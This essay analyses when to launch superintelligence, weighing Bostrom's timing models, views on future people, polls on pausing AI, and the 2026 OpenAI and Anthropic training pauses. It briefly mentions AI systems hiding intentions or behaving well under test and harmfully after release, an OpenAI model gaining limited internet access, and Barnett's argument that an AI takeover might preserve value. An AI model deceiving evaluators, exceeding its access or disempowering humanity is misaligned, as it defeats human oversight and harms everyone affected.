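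He rejects that view, arguing that people may lose interest in living longer because old age now brings illness and loneliness, both of which he expects superintelligence to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but not that someone's 500th year would be worth as much to them as their 30th. The models' results depend on those much later years keeping at least some of that value.

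### Is the death rate right?

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times today's actual rate of 0.76%, so it favours an early launch. But using 0.76% for every future year would tilt the result too far towards waiting, because it implies that people alive today will live another 132 years on average. Their death rate will rise as they get older. On the UN-based figures given earlier, about 0.8% of the people alive in 2025 will die in each year of the first decade, 1.1% in the second, 1.4% in the third and 2.3% in the fifth.

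The stopping rule still works when the death rate changes, because it only compares launching at a given moment with waiting slightly longer. The death rate that matters is therefore the one around the time of launch. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls at a *k* of 0.1, a constant death rate of 2.5% gives a wait of 9.5 years, and a constant rate of 0.76% gives 21. The rising rate gives about 17 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 9%, compared with 19% after 9.5 years.

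The correction also matters for people who are less worried about AI. At a starting risk of 10%, the best choice is to launch immediately under Bostrom's death rate, but to wait about four years under the rising rate. A person who cares only about living longer should still not want to wait many decades, as Bostrom concludes, but the best delays in his tables are too short, by nearly half in the main example.

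### The same rule for humanity's survival

The formula changes if the aim is to save humanity from extinction or permanent collapse, however many individuals die in the meantime. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a non-AI catastrophe of that kind, and suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent all of them. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a safe launch at a rate of *kp*, but exposes humanity to *h*(1 − *p*) of additional danger. The two are equal when

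*p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

Binder's 2021 model uses the same reasoning. As Bostrom describes it, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, relative to its current level, at the same rate as background danger is accumulating.

The table compares the goals and background rates for a risk that starts at 50% and falls at a *k* of 0.1. The last two rows use Ord's estimates.

| Goal | Background rate per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
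|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| The same, with the rising death rate | About 1.1% at launch | 9% | About 17 years |
| The same, with today's death rate forever | 0.76% | 6% | 21 years |
| Humanity's survival, all non-AI risks | 0.094% | 0.9% | About 40 years |
| Humanity's survival, natural risks only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | About 108 years |

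Every row of the table uses the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it becomes safer. The waits differ by a century because the goals and the background dangers counted are different. If the true non-AI risk is 0.094% a year, someone who wants to protect humanity but counts only asteroids and volcanoes will wait 108 years instead of 40, which reduces humanity's chance of getting through safely from about 95% to 90%.

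Launching after 9.5 years would reduce that chance to about 80%. But if humanity waits 40 years, about 40% of the people alive today will have died, and this conflict remains whatever the background rate.

Slow safety research makes the conflict worse. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 2% a year, the best wait is zero in Bostrom's basic model and about 120 years in the survival version. Such long waits make sense only if research keeps making the launch safer for decades. If progress stopped after ten years, there would be no reason to wait any longer.

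*how do ai timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler test. It argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. This is a useful first guess, but it leaves out how quickly the AI risk can be reduced. A 50% AI risk is no reason to wait if nobody can reduce it, while even a 2% risk is worth waiting to reduce if it falls by 10% a year and the background danger is only 0.094%.

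Binder's model also explains why a government might launch sooner than is good for humanity. Suppose humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, but a government fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war. If AI risk falls at a rate of *k* = 0.1, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%, while the government would launch at about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then make things worse, because the government would launch immediately instead of waiting.

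### Objections to the paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accused Bostrom of recklessness for analysing only the interests of people alive today and leaving the impersonal view for later. He thought this let Bostrom argue for a rapid launch and then answer any objections by saying he was only exploring one moral view.

Häggström also complained that the paper recommends an immediate launch in some cases even when the risk is 95%. It does, but in the basic timing model this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. If research lowers it by 10% a year, the same model gives a wait of 15 years. The paper therefore gives little support for rushing ahead to anyone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous and that research can quickly make it safer.

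His objection about consent is harder to answer. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he wouldn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. The paper doesn't discuss consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, however good the odds, but most of the people superintelligence would put at risk have no say in whether a company launches it.

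A reader on LessWrong made a similar point about the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably decide, but it is still useful to work out the trade-offs beforehand. He added that the real decision would probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the result can't justify a launch on its own.

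### A lottery with the same odds

Another reader objected to footnote 21, which says that AI risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that would die in the launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second option horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the surviving 3% could have children.

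Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. His first model shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%, and it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and pointed out that the lottery would leave some people with far longer lives than others.

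He is right about the 97%, and people who quote it as his recommendation are misusing it. But the reader replied that the later models raise the same problem with smaller numbers. In the basic timing model, with a 50% risk and 5% progress a year, launch comes after about nine years, when the remaining risk is 32%, and people gain an average of 774 more years. By the footnote's reasoning, this is equivalent to killing 32% of humanity to extend the lives of the others. The distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance is also weak here, because a developer who launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

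### What people care about besides a long life

Several critics said the models leave out most of what people value, including their children's happiness, the world continuing after them and, for some, living in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does cover concern for relatives. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for her sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

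They don't cancel out if people also care about what happens after everyone now alive has died. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, they could then delay the launch from 9.4 years to nearly 20, which cuts the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%.

Bostrom defended the paper by saying that the person-affecting view is only one part of ethics and that he wanted to work out what it implies. He doesn't claim that it is correct. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic added that Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" in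 his conclusion without repeating that this holds only on one moral view.

Others wanted the models to include outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to enslave everyone else. The models treat a failed launch as only the loss of a person's remaining life. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold in the main example would halve to just under 10%, and the wait would grow from 9.5 years to about 16.

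Some readers thought Bostrom should have estimated the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence, or of preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. The paper considers the first possibility but gives it no probability, and doesn't mention the second. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods already work. But he also thought that hardly anyone uses them and that longevity research had been slow. If those readers are more optimistic than he is about either field, they should prefer a later launch, even on his own view of what matters.

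The recommended delay in Bostrom's model gets shorter as research lowers the risk. The risk threshold for launching stays the same, so a year of progress brings the launch a year closer. A reader worried that the model would never allow a launch, because a three-year delay recommended today would be replaced by another three-year delay next year. That would happen only if researchers made no progress, or if people kept changing how much risk they would accept.

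Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. It assumes that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date, but in practice a badly designed pause could move AI work into military programmes. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also discredit the people who asked for it. A critic on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration without mentioning its assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other work.

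## Does the answer depend on whether future people count?

It usually does if the pause is long. Someone who counts only people alive today would rarely want to wait more than a few decades for superintelligence, because too many of those people would die first. If they also count possible future people, they can accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety, since those who die waiting are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live.

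### Why delay looks cheap on the impersonal view

The best-known argument for this starts with a huge estimate of what delay would lose. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined that humanity would eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. With lifespans of about a century, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. About two people die every second today.

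A delay loses only as much of the future as the delay lasts, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He advised utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, to minimize existential risk.

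By this reasoning, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers AI risk by one part in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, the break-even reduction was 0.76 points, or 7.6 million times as much.

Most of that gap disappears once other dangers are included. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10 million years, so nobody who wants it to survive should wait that long. On his figures for all non-AI risks, each year of waiting adds about 0.09 percentage points of risk that superintelligence might have removed, so a year's delay has to lower AI risk by at least that much to be worthwhile. That is about a ninth of the 0.85 points that someone who counts only living people would require with the same dangers included. On the impersonal view, background risk accounts for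 almost all the harm from waiting.

The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use it for what humanity would lose by going extinct, whereas Bostrom meant what is lost through delay. The newer usage makes it easy to forget that, on the impersonal view, delay is also an enormous loss and is small only in comparison with extinction.

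The figure of 10 million years also depends on valuing the distant future as much as the present. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but even a small discount greatly reduces the number. If each year's wellbeing counts 1% less than the year before, a year's delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year.

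Matthew Barnett favours at least a slight discount on future lives because predictions about the distant future are less reliable. That is a good reason to doubt that a particular pause will improve the far future, but we can account for it by assuming that the pause removes less risk. It doesn't make a life in the year 3000 worth less than a life today. A better objection is that humanity's future may be short anyway. If people still faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year after a safe launch, their future would last 1,000 years on average, and making the launch one percentage point safer would justify a delay of up to ten years.

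### Which premise does most of the work?

The calculations by the PauseAI supporter and the commenter on Decker's blog depend more on the size of the future than on low natural risk. Both writers treated the delay as a tiny loss from an enormous future, and neither mentioned asteroids or volcanoes.

An invented example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose a thirty-year pause would lower AI risk from 20% to 10%, and a successful superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths. About 28% of the people alive today would die during the wait. Launching now would preserve 80% of the value of an immediate, certain success. The table shows how much the pause would preserve.

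| Who counts | Natural hazards only | All non-AI risks, on Ord's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 65% | 63% |
| Future people too | 90% | 87% |

Counting future people raises the result by about 25 points and reverses the answer, while counting all the non-AI risks lowers it by three points at most. Background risk changes the answer only in close cases. Suppose thirty years of research lowered AI risk from 20% to just 18%. Someone who counts future people should then wait if natural hazards are the only other danger, but should launch now if Ord's estimates of the other risks are right.

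### Would an AI takeover empty the future?

Barnett questions whether extinction by AI would destroy the future's value at all. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build a later civilisation, but an AI that killed or disempowered humanity might build one itself and settle the galaxies humans could have settled. Utilitarians value wellbeing regardless of species, so if the AIs' lives were about as valuable as human lives, the impersonal view would give little reason to prevent a takeover. The main victims would be people alive today, who also stand to lose most from a delay. He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, which isn't part of utilitarianism.

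He compares a takeover to one human generation dying and another replacing it, though he considers the deaths terrible in both cases. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend a delay by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious, or that a takeover would lead to immense suffering. But he says effective altruists rarely make these arguments, and he suspects that more of them have argued that AI systems probably will be conscious.

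His challenge still applies if the successors' lives are somewhat less valuable. Let *s* be the value of a future run by such AI, as a share of the value of a good human future. Preventing a takeover saves only 1 − *s* of that value, while a pandemic or nuclear war that left no successors would lose all of it. On Ord's non-AI figures, a year of delay has to lower AI risk by about 0.09/(1 − *s*) percentage points. That is 0.09 points if the AI future is worthless, 0.18 if it is half as good as a human one, and 0.9 if it is 90% as good. In the last case, the required reduction is about as large on the impersonal view as on the person-affecting view. This assumes that the AI would be safe from those other catastrophes. On Barnett's own estimate of a 1% extinction risk this century, the required reduction is only about 0.1 points a year, even if the AI future is 90% as good.

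One participant in the discussion objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparably valuable, and wasn't sure that AI systems would matter morally at all. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, because an AI future could also be far better than a human one. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors feel nothing and their future is worthless. For *s* to average 1, their future would have to be twice as good as the human one in the other half of cases, and Barnett would need more than uncertainty to show that.

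Another participant argued that humanity itself is people's only guide to what is worth valuing. Later generations will inherit human genes and culture, so they will probably share many present values, while AI systems may share few. Barnett replied that real AI systems will learn from human data, so their values won't be arbitrary. This is reasonable for AI in general but less convincing for an AI that has just killed everyone, because its training evidently failed to give it at least one very important human value.

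The same participant thought that living people have obligations to the next generations and no right to hand those generations' influence to AI. This reply doesn't depend on how happy the AI would be. But the participant thought people owe much less to very distant generations, so the reply supports protecting grandchildren more than it supports protecting the trillions of lives in Bostrom's argument.

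Others accepted Barnett's charge. The participant who had asked for evidence was content to value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed humanity. Barnett said that he doesn't consider any moral view objectively more reasonable than another and wanted only to show what impartial utilitarianism implies. If his argument succeeds, it removes one justification for a pause but doesn't show that a pause would be wrong.

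He also doubted that most people care much about the species. He imagined a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and different humans replace them. He suspected that most people would prefer the first. He is probably right, but the first option also gives people a century of happiness instead of two years of misery. Their preference suggests that there is a limit to what they would sacrifice for the survival of the species, but it doesn't show that the limit is low.

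### The person-affecting case for speed

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contained the idea behind his 2026 model. He reasoned that if nobody alive could expect to benefit from settling space, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, which on the person-affecting view would be a disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. But if advanced technology might let some living people survive for an immensely long time, they have much more to lose, both from extinction and from dying before the technology arrives. He therefore thought that a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view has to balance speed against safety, while one who takes the impersonal view should always choose safety.

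Barnett illustrated this conflict by supposing that a ten-year pause would halve AI risk, from 2% to 1%. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. His total is close to the UN's projection, but weighing all those deaths against the one-percentage-point reduction in risk assumes that, without the pause, AI would have prevented every death from the first day.

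He added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would fail the test. It does fail at the simple break-even rate, which requires a two-year pause to reduce the risk by about 1.5 points. But if the pause causes only 65% of the deaths that occur, the high result in the earlier illustration, the required reduction falls to 0.98 points and the pause just breaks even.

Barnett also suggested that delay is rational for people who put extinction risk above about 50%, and that speed makes more sense for those who put it below about 15%. But the choice also depends on how fast research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model with a realistic death rate, even a 10% risk justifies waiting about four years if the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year.

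Habryka conceded that his case for slowing AI is much weaker if future people don't matter. He would probably still support some slowing on that view, but less forcefully. He thought a number of the actions people take to slow AI would then do more harm than good. Even so, he considered the present rush unwise.

### People born during the wait

The person-affecting view has trouble with people born during a pause. As Bostrom explained in a 2003 footnote, any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so who is born. Hardly anyone born decades into a pause would have been born without it, so on a strict reading of the view, their interests give no reason for or against pausing. But on the UN's projections, about 40% of the people alive in 2055 will have been born since 2025, and anyone deciding on a launch that year could hardly ignore them.

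The best choice under this view therefore changes over time. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by about a tenth each year, a planner who counts only people alive at the start should wait about 17 years. A planner who counts everyone alive at each moment should wait about 19 years, because births keep the average death rate down to around 0.9%. The gap would be wider for longer waits, because more of the original population would be old.

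If the deaths of people born after 2025 count as a loss but their lives don't count as a gain, every birth makes waiting look worse. A 10% risk in 2055 means about 0.6 billion expected deaths among people who were alive in 2025, but about 1 billion among everyone alive in 2055. Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to treat the existence of new people as good in itself, and so accept part of the impersonal view.

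### Do people's wishes for the future count?

A person-affecting view can also give weight to the future, because living people care about their children and many care whether humanity survives. Extinction would defeat those wishes. Concern for living relatives can support either slowing AI or not slowing it. When one participant in their mid-twenties said that slowing AI was a great deal for them personally, Barnett asked whether they had any elderly relatives they cared about. The wish for humanity to survive favours safety much more consistently.

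How far concern for future people favours safety depends on how strong that concern is. The table adds the loss of humanity's future to the deaths of everyone alive, and shows how much AI risk a year of delay must then remove to be worthwhile.

| Importance of humanity's future | Ordinary deaths only | With Ord's non-AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points | 0.85 points |
| Equal to the lives of everyone alive | 0.38 | 0.47 |
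| 10 times as great | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 100 times as great | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| A billion years of it, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument | 0.0000001 | 0.09 |

The case for a longer wait doesn't depend on accepting Bostrom's trillions of future lives. Valuing humanity's future ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive lowers the required reduction in risk from 0.85 points to 0.09.

The table also shows that whether future people count decides the case for a five-year pause only if the pause would lower existential risk by between about 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points. A larger reduction would justify the pause on every row, and a smaller one would not justify it on any row once non-AI risks count. Barnett said he would reject a five-year delay that lowered the risk by only 0.001 points and would seriously consider supporting one that lowered it by 10, though he found so large a reduction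 implausible. Both figures fall outside the range where the moral dispute matters. Two participants thought that five years would remove 10 points or more. If they are right, people can support a five-year pause without agreeing about future generations.

### What do polls show?

Most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, but pollsters have asked little about what they would give up to slow it down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63%, with 2% answering "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar 64% from a later survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Both questions are about speed in general and mention no downside to slowing down.

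Support is about as high for an actual pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported that in the summer of 2025, 67% of Americans favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% were opposed. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed a pause, but not what benefits it might delay. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported slightly higher support for the bill in Congress.

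When pollsters mention a downside of slowing AI, it is often losing ground to China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority wanted stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead. These answers suggest that voters still support caution when reminded of one downside, but losing a lead over China is very different from having a relative die before a cure arrives.

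A 2025 Harris poll came closer. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs". The other 23% wanted faster breakthroughs even if that meant mistakes. The question didn't specify whether the breakthroughs were cancer drugs or better phones, and few people would choose an option that mentions mistakes.

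An earlier question, from Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (January 2024), was more balanced because it mentioned better lives and richer economies as well as safety risks. Only 47% leaned towards slowing AI development, while 24% leaned towards speeding it up and 29% took neither side. Mentioning the benefits may have lowered support, but the date, the middle option and the absence of the word "pause" could also explain the difference from 67%.

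CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, yet they would rather slow it than speed it up. Very few want to stop it completely, which fits a preference for a limited delay better than one for a permanent ban. But respondents answered separate questions about AI's benefits and its pace, so they never had to trade one against the other.

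These polls also can't show that the public shares the impersonal view. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Nearly two-thirds think AI is moving too fast, and many of them are probably worried about more immediate harms than the loss of future generations.

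Age differences in surveys are only weak evidence about people's motives. If people judged AI by their own chances of living to benefit from it, the young should be more willing to wait than the old. The Associated Press survey found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, but young workers may fear for their jobs. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age, and Axios reported similar answers across generations.

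Pollsters could more usefully ask people whether they would accept a ten-year delay in treatments that might save their relatives in exchange for a stated reduction in the risk of extinction. They could then ask whether the answer would change if everyone alive today were safe either way and only later generations were at risk.

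## Would a pause stay temporary?

The calculations so far assume that a pause ends and that developers then build superintelligence. If a ten-year pause delays a cure for ageing, the people who die in those ten years miss it, whereas everyone misses it if the pause never ends.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefits, as an example with invented risks shows. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that. Bostrom assumes people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching now therefore gives people an average of 1,120 more years (80% of 1,400). If the pause ends on time, about 8% of people die during it, but the safer launch raises the average to about 1,170. If the pause becomes permanent, the average is 40. On these numbers, pausing raises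 the average only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below about 4%.

The table gives the same limit for a higher starting risk, and for someone who also counts future people. It leaves out non-AI catastrophes during the ten years. Including them would lower the figures by less than two points.

| Who counts | AI risk falls from 20% to 10% | AI risk falls from 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
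| People alive now | 4% | 29% |
| Future people too, if a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing | 11% | 33% |
| Future people too, if a future without superintelligence is half as good | 25% | 100% |

People who think AI is very dangerous can accept a substantial chance that the pause never ends. In the last cell, even a permanent ban is no worse than launching now, because both preserve half the value of a good future. For someone who puts the risk at 20% and counts only people alive today, even a small chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough to reject it.

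### Why governments might keep extending it

Matthew Barnett argued in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate that a pause could easily become indefinite. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That range covers restrictions that end after, say, fifteen years as well as those that never end, so it is not an estimate of the chance in the table. He discussed a permanent ban separately and gave no figure.

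Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default, because he knew of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many people who fear AI think a system could hide its intentions even from researchers who examine it closely. Without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside AI models, he doubted that anyone could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

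He also thought other people would defend the ban for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping the world as it is. Governments might also fear that lifting the ban would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities because of the computing power built up during the pause. This would give them more reason to extend the pause the longer it lasted.

But Barnett also gave a strong reason to expect a pause to collapse. He thought a country that broke the agreement could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments haven't managed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for not cooperating is much smaller. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. One participant replied that countries would almost certainly rather end the pause than live under such a regime, so campaigning for a pause adds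 little to the risk of totalitarianism. Barnett thought a totalitarian world government was more likely than this participant suggested.

Cheaper computing also makes a permanent ban harder to enforce. According to Barnett, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $240,000 in thirty years, even if nobody improves the algorithms. He also cited an estimate of the human brain's computing power that suggests developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the pause threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

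A ban lasting decades would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller training runs, or also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Bostrom warns that a pause might hold only until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it. The pause would then be temporary, but it would end before anyone had made AI safe.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Barnett cites German nuclear power as an example of a temporary halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium and shut down the country's oldest reactors, which never restarted. That summer, parliament voted to close all the remaining plants by the end of 2022, and the last three stopped in April 2023.

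This shows that a fixed end date doesn't guarantee that a pause will be temporary. But Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power before the moratorium. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lifetimes only in late 2010. The moratorium suspended that extension. Fukushima led Germany to return to an earlier policy, which a large anti-nuclear movement had fought for over decades.

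An AI pause is most likely to follow the same course in a country where many people already want to abolish advanced AI. The United States isn't such a country yet, since CBS News found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. A serious accident could change that, as Fukushima changed German politics.

Germany also lost less than the world would lose from a permanent AI ban. It could get electricity from other sources, and neighbours such as France kept their reactors. If every country banned superintelligence, nobody could import the medicines it might have discovered.

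### A moratorium that scientists lifted

Barnett acknowledged that some moratoria end quickly. One of his examples is the 1974 halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

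By matching the precautions to each experiment, the biologists were able to restart most of the work while they were still unsure about some of the dangers. They also wanted to get back to their research, much as AI companies and their investors would want to end a pause.

Developers could treat weaker AI systems in a similar way, by releasing them in stages with precautions that suit each one. Superintelligence is a harder case because it might behave well during tests and cause harm after its release, whereas biologists could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

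### Who would end a worldwide ban?

Bostrom worries that a moratorium could turn into a "de facto permaban". He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, they think "not today" and choose a later one.

He says this could happen even if nobody is indecisive. The people with influence over the launch may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting several decades. By then, others would have taken their place and would have their own reasons to wait.

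In his basic model, however, replacing the decision-makers doesn't by itself cause an endless delay, because new ones with as long left to live as their predecessors should launch at the same level of risk. The delay becomes endless if safety research stops reducing the risk before it falls to that level, but each new group still expects more research to make the launch safer.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. If governments tightly enforced a ban everywhere, no country could pressure the others to lift it by continuing development.

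Bostrom also thinks a ban is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the very idea of superintelligence. But campaigners may need such a movement to get a treaty at all. A smaller agreement would be less likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

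### Conditions for ending a pause

Most campaigners don't ask for a permanent ban, but the conditions they set for ending a pause may be very hard to meet. Barnett's argument about proof applies most clearly to PauseAI, which wants AI to be provably safe. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that even Amodei, who thinks developers can make the risks very small, says they can never reduce them to zero. If PauseAI insisted on strict proof, its pause could last forever even if AI became safer than most technologies people use.

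To lift its ban, the Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus, which is a lower bar than proof, but it also requires public support, so the ban could continue after scientists were satisfied. Governments could instead allow a launch once the estimated risk fell below an agreed limit. Bostrom sees the appeal of safety standards over an outright ban, but thinks sensible standards could be difficult to write precisely enough.

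Barnett would rather require AI companies to carry liability insurance and get licences to deploy powerful systems. But licensing could also lead to the outcome he fears, because a licensing agency could keep tightening restrictions. He partly blames nuclear regulators' ability to do the same for the near-absence of growth in American nuclear capacity since 1990.

One participant in the 2023 debate wanted strict oversight to continue forever, but would have allowed any kind of AI that experts judged safe. The participant compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory research. Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. Much less would be lost under this kind of permanent oversight than under a permanent ban, provided that experts eventually approved advanced systems.

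In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume without having to prove anything safe, but would go as slowly as they could without losing. This would keep the United States from pausing alone indefinitely. If the talks succeeded, the slowdown would last many years, and governments would still need to decide when to end it.

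Bostrom thinks Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, because online material for their book suggests genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity build it safely. Even if such children were born next year, they would need about twenty years to grow up and learn the field. By then, other people would be in charge of the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and might not want superintelligence at all.

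An expiry date would make a pause less likely to become permanent, because governments would have to agree to renew it, rather than agree to end it as they would under a treaty of unlimited duration. But one powerful country could refuse to renew the pause before AI was safe.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and both pauses ended quickly. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, until August 28, while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The pause was partial, since smaller-scale training continued,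 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. That pause has also ended. The company resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

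Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January, and the delay was still in force at the start of December. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

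Outsiders can't easily check that claim. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The newsletter does accept that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

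These cases are weak evidence about how long a treaty would last. A company that pauses alone risks falling further behind its rivals every week, and its executives can restart training whenever they choose. Under an effective treaty, all the leading developers would stop, so none would lose ground to the others. Governments would have to agree before anyone resumed. Barnett and Bostrom fear a permanent ban mainly because such a treaty could remove the pressure to restart.

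The companies also had an easier problem to solve. OpenAI was repairing weaknesses in its own systems and could test the repairs by having AI agents try to escape. A treaty might require evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and nobody yet knows how to provide that evidence.

If anything, the company pauses are better evidence that a developer might resume too soon. OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
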